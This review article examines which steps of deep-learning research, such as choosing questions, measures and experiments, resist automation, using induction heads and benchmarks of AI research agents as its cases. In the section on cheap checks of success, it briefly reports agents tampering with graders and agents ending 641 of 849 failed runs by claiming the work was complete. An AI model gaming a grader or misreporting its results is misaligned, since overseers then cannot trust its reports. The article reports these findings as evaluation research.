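# Human judgment in the science of deep learning: which research steps resist automation

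## What a deep learning finding consists of, and what a script can rerun

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that builds programs out of neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure sets the parameters by repeatedly feeding the network examples, computing the loss (a single number for how wrong the outputs are), and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A network generalizes if it also does well on examples that were not in its training data.

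The science of deep learning studies how neural networks train, why they generalize and what they compute internally. Its experiments run on computers, so it is an obvious candidate for automation. Researchers already script much of the work, and they now give some of it to AI agents, which are language models that plan, write code, run experiments and act on the results over many steps. Some research steps have so far depended on human judgment, and breaking a single finding into its parts helps show which ones. A finding here is a claim about how neural networks behave or compute, together with the experiments that support it.

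### Induction heads

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds an update to each vector.

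The layers contain attention heads. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a head's basic job as moving information from one token's vector to another's. For each token, the head computes weights over that token and all the earlier ones. The weights add up to one and set how much the head copies from each position. The table of these weights is called the attention pattern, and anyone with access to the model can print and inspect it.

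Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied tiny transformers with one or two layers that contained only attention heads. In a two-layer model, they measured how strongly each second-layer head used the output of each first-layer head. Only one first-layer head mattered in this way, and several second-layer heads used its output. The researchers then inspected those second-layer heads on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. When a phrase was repeated, the heads attended to earlier copies of the token that was about to come next.

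If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. This takes two attention heads in different layers. A head sets its weights by comparing the vector at the current position with the vector at each earlier position, and nothing in B's vector shows that A came before it. So a head in the lower layer first copies information about the preceding token into each position. The induction head can then match the current A against that information, attend to B and copy it. A set of components that together carry out one computation, like these two heads, is called a circuit.

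Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, wanted to find these heads in models far too large to take apart by hand, so they defined them by how they behave on meaningless text. Draw N tokens at random and write the same N tokens again after them. Nothing can predict the first half. In the second half the only help available is that everything has happened before, so a head that points to the right place there must be relying on the repetition and not on which words usually go together. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) gives the score of a head h in a form equivalent to this:

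$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} a^{h}_{N+i,\;i+1}$$

Here $a^{h}_{t,j}$ is the weight that head h at position t gives to position j. Position N+i holds the second copy of the i-th token, and position i+1 holds the token that followed the first copy. In the sequence *cup north seven cup north seven*, an induction head at the second *cup* should put its weight on the first *north*, and at the second *north* it should put its weight on the first *seven*. If these two weights are 0.9 and 0.8, the score is their mean, 0.85.

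The calculation needs no human attention. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), a study of a model with 66 billion parameters, gives it as a short algorithm, and other researchers have since run versions of it on other models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, score 0.3 or higher, and that some reach 0.98. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives top scores between 0.869 and 0.978 for eight small open models, where a random head would score about 0.011. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) uses sequences of random speech tokens as well as text.

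A fixed script like this, which runs a specified experiment and reports specified numbers, is a pipeline. It will return a number for every attention head in any transformer whose internals can be inspected.

### What people had decided before the script ran

Someone had to decide that this attention pattern was worth scoring. Olsson and colleagues are unusually specific about who did what. Chris Olah first noticed a bump in the loss curve of a two-layer model, thought to ask which tokens' losses changed most across the bump, and made the connection to in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions that comes from earlier parts of the same text. Olah, Neel Nanda and Catherine Olsson then wrote the programs that score the heads.

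People also decided that the score captures the behavior. The definition Olsson and colleagues gave requires the head to attend to the right earlier token and to raise the probability of that token. The formula above measures only the attention. It is also easy to get wrong. Their recipe averages the attention going to tokens that "preceded the same token in earlier repeats", which, taken literally, means the token before the earlier copy instead of the token after it. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses the same name, prefix matching score, for attention to the first copy of the token itself. All three versions run without errors, and only someone who understands what the heads are for can tell that two of them measure something else.

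A correct formula still covers only the behavior its designers had in mind. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) had to introduce a new score to detect heads that copy whole words made of several tokens. It is based on attention to the last token of the word instead of the next token. Researchers also have to choose a cut-off for what counts as an induction head, because scores run along a continuum. Some take the top 2% of heads, while others count those scoring above 0.3.

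Induction heads became famous for a larger claim, that they might account for most in-context learning in large models. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the gap between a model's loss on the 50th token of a passage and its loss on the 500th. They chose these positions "somewhat arbitrarily", but other choices led them to the same conclusions. They found that the gap jumps from under 0.15 to roughly 0.4 early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The loss is in natural-log units, so a gap of 0.4 means the model gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads form in the same window, and the bump in the loss curve occurs then too.

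Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used "in-context learning" in its more common sense of few-shot learning, where a model sees ten solved examples of a task and is asked for the next answer. In 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters, they compared the effect of disabling induction heads with that of disabling function vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples illustrate. When they disabled induction heads but spared the top function vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell about as much as when they disabled random heads. Disabling function vector heads reduced accuracy sharply. Measured by the loss gap that Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank with model size.

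So two defensible measures gave conflicting answers about how important the same heads are. Rerunning the induction score could not have exposed the problem, which lay in the other measure and in what each team meant by in-context learning. This is a question of construct validity, or how well a measurement captures the property researchers use it to measure. The importance of these heads may also depend on the architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that models that gain layers during training, or pass through the same layers repeatedly, rely on induction heads more than a standard model does, though function vector heads still matter more for few-shot learning in all of these models.

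Finally, people decided what would count as an exception. One-layer transformers never form induction heads and barely learn in context. A script would report only the low scores. Olsson and colleagues read those scores as support for the induction-head hypothesis, since induction heads normally need two layers. To test this, they altered the architecture so that each position's key, the part of its vector that heads match against, could blend with the key of the position before. This change makes the lower-layer head unnecessary, and one-layer models with it did acquire in-context learning.

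Other cases are less clear-cut. Some induction heads in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, seem to use a different mechanism that relies on information about token positions. They still count, because the definition covers only behavior. One head in a model of 13 billion parameters helps translate between English, French and German. Its score for attending is 0.85, but its copying score is only 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.89 for a head that copies literally. It appears in the paper as an induction head. A stricter reader could have classified it differently, which would have removed one of the better examples of induction heads doing abstract work.

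### Six steps

The decisions behind a finding fall into six steps.

| Step | What the researcher has to judge | In the induction-head work |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which unknown is worth the time | How do very small transformers compute their predictions? |
| Experiment | What to run, and what to compare it with | Train models of one to six layers and save 200 snapshots of each |
| Anomaly | Which result conflicts with what there was reason to expect | A bump in a loss curve that otherwise falls smoothly |
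| Measure | Which number stands for the property of interest | The induction score; the gap in loss between token 50 and token 500 |
| Mechanism | Which internal computation produces the behavior | Two heads in different layers |
| Stopping | When the evidence answers the question | Publish a firm claim for small attention-only models and a hedged one for large models |

Real projects do not follow these steps in order. Elhage and colleagues published the two-layer mechanism in December 2021, before the paper on the bump came out. The steps do not call for separate talents either, since what researchers call taste covers picking the problem, designing the experiment and drawing the conclusion. The last row is perhaps the most debatable. Olsson and colleagues had disabled heads one at a time in their small models but not in their large ones, so their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.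 They wrote of whether the conclusion carries over from small to large, "Obviously this is a matter of judgment." They published anyway, partly to encourage others to report evidence of this kind. More than three years later, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) still described it as unclear when and why the heads form on natural language.

### Why a cheap check of success matters

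Suppose someone asks an AI agent to train a two-layer transformer whose best head scores above 0.95 on the repeated-token test, in as few training steps as possible. The agent can try a setting, run the script, read the result and try again, hundreds of times if the models are small. Most of its ideas can be bad, because the script can reject them using little compute. Now suppose someone asks the agent to find out whether induction heads matter for the way large models use their context. No program returns a number that answers this question, so the agent would find it hard to tell a long run of failed attempts from a run of good ones.

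The training request is a scored task, meaning that a program can measure success without human judgment. The other request is an open-ended question, and no program can determine whether anyone has answered it well. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) turns published papers into scored tasks by removing each paper's new method and giving the agent the remaining code, a description of the goal and a grading program that it can call as it works. The process started with 1,387 conference papers and produced five tasks. Several of the filters had nothing to do with scoring (for instance, the experiments had to fit on one modest GPU), but *ResearchGym* names reliable grading as the main bottleneck to adding more tasks.

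Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey *Autonomous Research Agents* that the most trustworthy results in automated discovery have come from systems that pair a generator with an automatic checker. In FunSearch, a language model proposes programs, and an evaluator runs them and keeps only those that work. In formal mathematics, a proof assistant accepts or rejects each proof.

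A check makes a step easier to automate, but the step can still be hard. In ResearchGym, an agent built on GPT-5, a model from 2025, beat the supplied baselines in only 1 of 15 runs. Checks can also reward the wrong thing, such as tampering with the grader, so Garikaparthi and colleagues run a second agent over the logs to catch it. Even without tampering, a score may not track what the researcher wants to know. Across the eight models in *Reading Without a Reader*, a higher top induction score did not reliably accompany a larger gain from context (the rank correlation was 0.57, which eight models are too few to distinguish from chance).

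The agent's own report can't serve as a check. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), another survey, cites a count of 849 failed runs by ten models working inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Of these, 641 ended with a message that the work was complete.

### What a script cannot do and what an agent cannot do

A script could not have found induction heads, but it does not follow that AI could not have found them. The claim about scripts is trivially true, because whoever writes a pipeline settles its question and its measure in advance, leaving no step at which the pipeline could choose a question or reject the measure. Better language models will not change that about pipelines.

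An AI agent differs from a script. Ding and colleagues define an autonomous research agent as a system that picks the next action itself, rather than leaving the choice to a human. Under that definition, an agent could choose a question or change a measure partway through a study. Whether agents do these things well is an empirical question, and the answer can change with each new model.

Agents already attempt every step of research. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, writes and runs the code, and produces a finished paper. The team submitted three of the system's papers to a conference workshop that accepts about 70% of submissions, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. People picked the most promising outputs at each stage but did not edit them. The team lists naive or underdeveloped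 ideas first among the system's common failures.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days each and $3,000 of model usage. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' papers, a design called a shadow evaluation. The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering unaided, but the graders rejected both of their papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. However, other groups have reported agents beating human experts on scored tasks, such as speeding up the training of a GPT-2-sized model.

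The contrast fits the idea that the missing check is what holds agents back, but doesn't prove it. The open-ended projects were also longer and less clearly defined than most scored tasks, the graders knew an AI had written the papers, and two questions are a small sample. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

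## Choosing the question

In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents didn't have to find a question, because researchers had already chosen the questions for two unpublished papers and decided that each deserved a paper. Researchers usually make this choice before they write any code. A poor choice wastes the work that follows, because even careful experiments aren't useful if nobody needs the answer.

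### What makes a question worth asking

A research question should have an uncertain answer. Suppose a researcher plans to test whether a larger network reaches a lower loss than a smaller one trained on the same data, and is already 95% sure that it does. The result would provide about 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with one bit if both answers were equally likely.

A research question should have an uncertain answer, and either answer should change what people believe or do. Nobody can predict the sixth decimal place of a model's final loss, but knowing it wouldn't be useful. For example, Yin and Steinhardt asked whether few-shot learning depends on induction heads. If it had collapsed without them, the case for their importance would have been stronger. In the larger models it didn't collapse, which gave researchers a reason to look at function vector heads instead.

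The question also has to be testable at a scale the researcher can afford. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch*, spell out what "testable" means for a system of AI agents that runs plasma physics simulations. The system turns each question into a conjecture with four parts, H = (M, D, Q, P). M is the physical model, D is the set of setups for which the claim should hold, Q is the quantity to measure, and P is the predicted range of that quantity. Simulations have numerical error, so each one gives a range of possible values, I, instead of a single value. A setup x refutes the conjecture only if this whole range falls outside the prediction:

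$$I_Q(x)\cap P(x)=\varnothing$$

If some values in the range fit the prediction and others don't, the conjecture stays unresolved. A comparable claim about neural networks might be that every two-layer attention-only transformer trained on ordinary text has at least one head with an induction score above 0.5. Researchers would get the range by training the same network several times with different random seeds.

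A precise claim can still turn out to be untestable. Zhu and Wu's main conjecture was that magnetic reconnection supplies at most 10% of the unexplained energy that a certain kind of plasma radiates. After 136 hours of investigation, the measured heating came to 12.74%, but that figure included heating from other sources, so the conjecture was still open.

Finally, the answer should be likely to hold for later models. This matters more in deep learning than in most sciences because new models keep replacing the ones researchers have studied. Induction heads have met this requirement so far, appearing in models from two-layer transformers in 2021 to Llama-3-8B. A finding about which wording gets the best answers from one model may not hold for its next version. Researchers can only guess at this in advance, so it is probably the hardest requirement to judge. It also conflicts with affordability,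 because small networks are cheap to train and easy to take apart, but what researchers learn from them may not apply to large ones.

### Research taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) counts skill at choosing questions as one of three parts of research taste, alongside experiment design and interpretation. The *Research Taste* entry on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, defines the term more narrowly, as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry.

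Tests of research taste usually leave out the choice of problem because it is hard to compare in practice. TasteVal, for example, gives every participant the same problem and measures the other two skills. A tester can compare two people's experiments by giving them the same problem and the same amount of computing time and seeing who gets further. To compare their choice of problem, the tester would have to find out what each problem would have led to, including the ones nobody pursued, which could take years. Tests that do touch on the choice of question therefore replace this outcome with something easier to obtain, such as peer-review scores, later publications or expert opinion.

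### Testing judgment against papers and experts

Peer review is the easiest source of labels to obtain, because conferences publish thousands of scores. Yamada and colleagues built an automated reviewer for The AI Scientist and tested whether it could predict which papers a major machine learning conference had accepted. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones, was 69% for papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% for papers from 2025, which the underlying model could not have seen in training. Guessing gives about 50%. Human reviewers also reached 66% in a consistency experiment at another conference.

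So a language model can predict reviewers' decisions about as well as other reviewers can. But a finished paper includes results, which a researcher choosing a question doesn't have yet. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the researcher's position. It turns 1,099 conference submissions back into proposals and asks models to judge whether the methods are sound. However, its labels are still the scores that reviewers gave after reading the full papers. A sound method can also answer a question that nobody cares about, and the submissions include only projects that someone thought were worth finishing.

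Another approach is to collect ideas from a model and check whether they resemble papers that later became influential. This tests how well the model predicts where the field went, which is closer to choosing a question. It works only if the model had no access to the later papers. It also misses good ideas that nobody pursued, and influence depends partly on fashion and on who wrote the paper. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead compares the mix of ideas from language models with the mix in published human papers. But a mismatch could mean that the models' ideas are worse or just that they are different.

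*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used expert preferences instead. The team started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for a four-month AI safety fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have motivated these proposals. The team selected 45 questions, including some of its own, and Opus 4.6 wrote 135 new proposals in response. Some of the research areas overlap with deep learning science, such as building models that misbehave in a controlled way to learn how misbehavior arises.

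Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. When two of them judged the same pair of proposals, they agreed about which was better only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement was 68% for the revised judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only strong-confidence judgments where the two scores differed by at least two points, and they capped how often any proposal could appear. On the remaining 92 pairs, the preferences implied by other researchers' scores matched the benchmark's label 77% of the time.

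Anthropic's Fable 5 matched the label 60% of the time at its highest reasoning setting and 48% at its lowest, so the extra thinking seems to have helped. Every other model tested, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored within the range that guessing could produce. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 came out too late to be included. The test was small, with 92 pairs drawn from only 50 proposals, so the pairs overlap.

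Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the motivating question, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised their accuracy on 18 affected pairs by 17 points.

A model that scored well on TASTE could stand in for an expert's opinion on a proposal. A low score is harder to interpret, because experts disagree for several reasons. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and found that in 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23% the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. In another 21% they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. Experiments could settle the disagreements about facts,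 but not the ones about weights. A model that gives more weight to novelty than the ten raters do would lose points even if it made no mistake.

The raters scored the problem and question separately from the approach, but the benchmark uses their overall scores. A proposal can therefore win because of its experimental plan, even if its question is less interesting. Nobody carried out the proposals, so TASTE can't show whether the experts were right.

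### Human and model ideas before and after execution

Two linked studies tested how reliable expert opinions of ideas are. In the earlier one, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the study of software that handles human language) to write one idea each. The researchers chose from seven topics, such as factuality, safety and math, and every idea had to involve a new way of prompting a language model. For each human idea, the team took one on the same topic from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

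The agent generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic and then ranked them. Only about 5% were left after the team removed near-duplicates, even though the agent's instructions listed the titles of its earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them. A language model then rewrote all the ideas, human and AI, in the same style so that reviewers couldn't tell them apart by their prose. In a small check, expert judges who tried to spot the AI ideas were right half the time.

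In 298 blind reviews, 79 researchers rated AI-generated research ideas as significantly more novel than human ones and slightly less feasible. This was the first statistically significant comparison of its kind. But the reviewers rated descriptions of projects that nobody had attempted.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had people carry out the ideas. They recruited 66 researchers, of whom 43 finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. Each researcher picked preferred topics and received a random idea from within them, without being told whether a person or the agent had written it. The researchers had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and submitted code and a four-page paper. They could change experimental details such as datasets and baselines, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote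 181 reviews of the finished projects. Some of these reviewers had also rated ideas in the earlier study. The table gives average scores out of 10 for the same ideas before and after execution.

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Expected or actual effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
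| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before execution and lower on every measure afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The final gap is significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate data point, but on none if each of the 43 projects does. Counting projects is safer because four or five reviews of the same paper are not independent. So the study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but only suggests that the human ideas were better after execution.

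Reviewers often seem to have scored the untested ideas as if they would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be a solid paper, "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Once there were results, the reviewers could also see missing baselines, high computing costs and methods that barely beat a simple prompt. Some AI ideas were also too ambitious for a small team. Six of them included evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, which the researchers carrying them out replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. The use of native speakers had been a major reason reviewers were excited about one of these ideas. Removing all six from the analysis didn't change the conclusions.

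The earlier scores were also poor predictors for individual ideas. The correlation between an idea's scores before and after execution was weak in most cases, and moderately negative for excitement about AI ideas. This is a problem for any test that uses expert preferences as its answer key, including TASTE, because a model could reproduce the experts' opinions perfectly and still choose projects that disappoint. TASTE's raters discussed their scores and the benchmark kept only confident judgments, which may make its labels more predictive, but confirming this would take an execution study.

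The follow-up is also limited as evidence about AI. Its ideas all concerned prompting, a narrow kind of research that takes unusually few resources. The human ideas got about 19 more hours of work on average, although reviewers rated the two groups' code quality the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, so we can infer little from the scores about what a current model would propose.

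### Who sets the question for an automated researcher

Automated systems that write whole papers choose questions too, but usually within limits that people set. Yamada and colleagues describe The AI Scientist as working within "a user-specified machine learning research subfield". In one version, people also supply starting code that reproduces a training run of a popular algorithm, while the other version writes its own code. Both versions build up a list of research directions, each with a title, a reason it would be interesting and an experimental plan, then search the literature and discard ideas too close to existing work.

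For the workshop submissions, the team gave the version without starting code a prompt describing the workshop's theme, the limitations of deep learning, including failed ideas for improving it. People then picked the final three manuscripts from the outputs for their fit with the theme, working code and correct formatting. The one that scored above the acceptance threshold reported a negative result, which suited a workshop devoted to such results. The team notes that without the filtering the system would have produced the same papers along with others, at a higher total cost. The filtering therefore doesn't change who wrote the papers, but it did let people decide which of the system's questions the reviewers saw.

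Zhu and Wu deliberately have a human researcher define the question, the scope and the budget, and leave the rest to agents. They argue that judging which conjecture deserves sustained computing time "remains a human responsibility", partly because ideas that AI agents select rarely hold up once someone carries them out. The studies by Si and colleagues don't support a claim that strong. The AI ideas ended up about half a point behind the human ones overall, and with 43 projects that gap could be due to chance.

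Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, tried the opposite arrangement. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol received a broad area, societal problems that can be studied with open data, and had to find its own question. It wrote down the first three questions that came to mind and marked them as obvious. It then listed at least six computing technologies that became possible around 2024 or later, looked for other fields where they would remove an obstacle, and wrote at least twelve more questions. It also had to check each question against six points:

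- whether the study would be possible without the new technology, which would make the technology mere decoration
- whether someone had already applied the technology, or an existing method, to the same problem
- whether the main result follows from definitions or from how the data are produced
- whether public ground truth exists for checking any judgments made by AI
- whether the technology or its published outputs are available to the agent
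- which decision would change, and in which direction, for each possible answer

The agent scored the questions itself, and GPT-6 Astra criticized the top five. Over five runs the agent wrote 77 candidates in nine fields, most often the environment, disasters and water, and food and agriculture. Most rejected candidates failed for reasons that the checks cover: the agent couldn't get the technology or its outputs, there was no public ground truth, the result followed from the definition of a threshold, or earlier work had already covered the question. In one run, the second-highest-scoring candidate was the question of whether general sound-separation software preserves faint bird calls, which the agent dropped because it couldn't access the software's model weights.

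In every run, the criticism from GPT-6 Astra changed how the agent measured or compared things, but never which question it chose. Although the runs had no access to one another, four of the five final studies used the same new satellite data product, in which a neural network condenses a year of images of each place into a list of numbers.

All five runs produced finished papers. Two other AI models then reviewed the papers and rated the questions 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the design, so the check against foregone conclusions worked imperfectly. In one run, for example, the agent tested a correction to satellite measurements that needed little correction and, unsurprisingly, found no consistent improvement. No person has yet rated the papers, although Fujimura plans a human evaluation. Fujimura considers the system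 weakest at choosing a question "whose answer matters and is not fixed by the design".

The wording of the area strongly affected which questions the agent proposed. Fujimura developed the system over 13 earlier runs, changing the instructions each time. With no area at all, the agent listed two candidates, chose a classical probability problem and finished within about 12 minutes. With computer science as the area, one run produced 15 candidates, of which 7 concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. The instructions had placed similar limits on the run itself, and Fujimura suspects that the agent was drawing its topics from its own working conditions. When the instructions named future AI research agents as the readers, most candidates from Claude Opus 5.5 concerned the behavior of language models or research practice (16 of 19 in one run and 15 of 18 in the next).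 After Fujimura removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, 14 of the next 15 candidates concerned such problems. These were not controlled experiments, since other instructions and sometimes the model changed between runs, but the shifts were large and happened repeatedly.

Most of this probably applies to questions about neural networks too. One sentence could determine whether an agent studies networks at all, and which kinds of questions it considers. No agent chose to study what happens inside a network in any of the 13 development runs, even when the area was computer science. An agent restricted to well-documented public resources would probably keep returning to the same small open models, as Fujimura's agent did with the same satellite data. The check for foregone conclusions applies directly. For example, the finding that models with lower loss give higher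 probability to the correct token follows from the definition of loss.

The requirement for public ground truth transfers less well. An agent that classifies wetlands can compare its answers with a national inventory, but there is no published inventory of what each attention head does. Applied strictly, the check would rule out any question about a network's mechanisms that relies on an AI's interpretation. An agent could sometimes test the interpretation by disabling the component and seeing what the network can no longer do. Fujimura's checks also don't cover whether the answer will hold for later models. The scoring has an axis for generality, but the reviewers gave the finished papers some of their lowest marks for it. The agent also ran its experiments on a laptop, with at most 30 minutes for each, so it could not have trained a large model to test whether an answer generalizes.

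## Designing experiments when success can be scored

Once researchers have a question, they choose which networks to train, what to compare them with and when to give up on an idea. Compute is usually scarce, so a better experiment designer makes more progress on the same hardware.

AI agents have improved most at designing experiments for scored tasks, where they get automatic feedback on whether each experiment helped. The best evidence comes from the TasteVal benchmark and a study of agents that trained small models to behave better.

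### How TasteVal separates design from coding

An agent can fail at a research task because it has bad ideas or because it writes buggy code. TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) separates these causes by splitting the work between a Researcher and a Coder. The Researcher, which is the model or person being tested, describes experiments in words and can't write or run experiment code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports the numbers without interpreting them or suggesting what to try next. If a description leaves out an important choice, a monitor sends it back so that the Coder never makes research decisions for the Researcher.

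The benchmark's eight tasks include choosing training data, training language models from scratch and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that solutions don't end up online, but they published the instructions for one they decided not to use. In that task, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens from about 5 billion in a collection of raw web text in nine languages. The Coder trains a small language model on the selection with a fixed script, and the score is the model's loss on clean text, averaged over the languages.

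Each language counts equally, but the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. An even split would repeat the Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher has to judge whether that much repetition helps and how strictly to filter out spam and cookie notices. In a sample exchange, the Researcher starts with an even split and no filtering as a baseline for later selections.

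Each run has a budget of 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-center GPU, and the Researcher can run only one experiment at a time. After each experiment, the Researcher sees a score on validation data. The final result comes from separate test data, and the Researcher never sees those scores.

For the human baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and budget as the models, and the best attempt became that task's baseline. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

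### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn measure skill at design by how much compute it saves. They rescale the scores so that a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert's final solution gets 1. Then they compare how long the expert and the model took to reach the same score, s:

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{GPU-hours the expert needs to reach } s}{\text{GPU-hours the model needs to reach } s}$$

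The multiplier is the expert's time to reach a score s divided by the model's time to reach it. Two runs rarely end at the same score, so s is the lower of the two final scores, and the run that ended lower counts as having used its whole budget. In Jaffe and Sherburn's example, the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours and the model first reaches 1 after 20 hours, so the multiplier is 40/20, or 2x. If a model with a 40-hour budget instead finished at 0.6, and the expert had passed 0.6 after 4 hours, the multiplier would be 4/40, or 0.1x.

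A 2x multiplier means reaching the same score in half the time on the same GPU. It doesn't mean a lab could reach that score equally fast with half as many GPUs, because a longer run gives the Researcher more chances to learn from one result before choosing the next experiment.

In the 2x example, the model goes on to reach a final score of 1.5, but this doesn't change its compute multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn deal with this in two ways. They report a separate performance multiplier, which compares final scores and ignores compute (1.5x in the example). They also compare each model with GPT-4, the experts or Opus 5.0, whichever is closest to it in release date, and convert the result into expert units. The figure for Opus 5.5, the newest model they tested, therefore comes from a comparison with Opus 5.0, and the conversion adds some uncertainty.

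### Results

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six runs per task. The table shows results for some of them, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
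| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Among the models in their standard setup, only Opus 5.5 has a multiplier whose whole interval lies above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. The comparison also puts the models at a slight disadvantage, since it sets their average run against the best of two or more experts. Opus 5.5 cost about $282 per run, including GPU time, and the experts cost about $9,123, mostly in salary.

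The trend is more reliable than any single figure, because the choice of tasks affects all the models in similar ways. A statistical test dated a change in the trend to 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Before that date, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months (95% interval 6.6 to 54). Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0). The faster rate is based on less than a year of releases, but it held up when Jaffe and Sherburn dropped the two newest models or changed how they chose the references.

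Final scores show no such acceleration. They doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8), with no statistically significant break. In a review of this subject, METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, builds all the metrics from two curves, which show the agent's score and the human's score at each level of spending. The compute multiplier compares the curves at the same score, and the performance multiplier compares them at the same spending. If the curves flatten late in a run, a small lead in score corresponds to a large saving in compute. Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.30x is equivalent to matching the experts' final score in about 17 of the 40 hours, but its final scores were only 14% higher than theirs. So agents are reaching expert-level results much sooner, while their final results are improving at the same rate as before.

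The split between Researcher and Coder doesn't seem to have held the models back. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs as a single agent, its multiplier was 0.80x, compared with 0.84x under the split.

### How the models used their experiments

To find out whether the models were proposing new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes:

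- Tuned submissions follow an existing recipe, perhaps with adjusted settings.
- Composed submissions combine published components that nobody had put together in that way.
- Modified submissions change the structure of at least one published component.
- Invented submissions include a structural component that doesn't exist in the literature.

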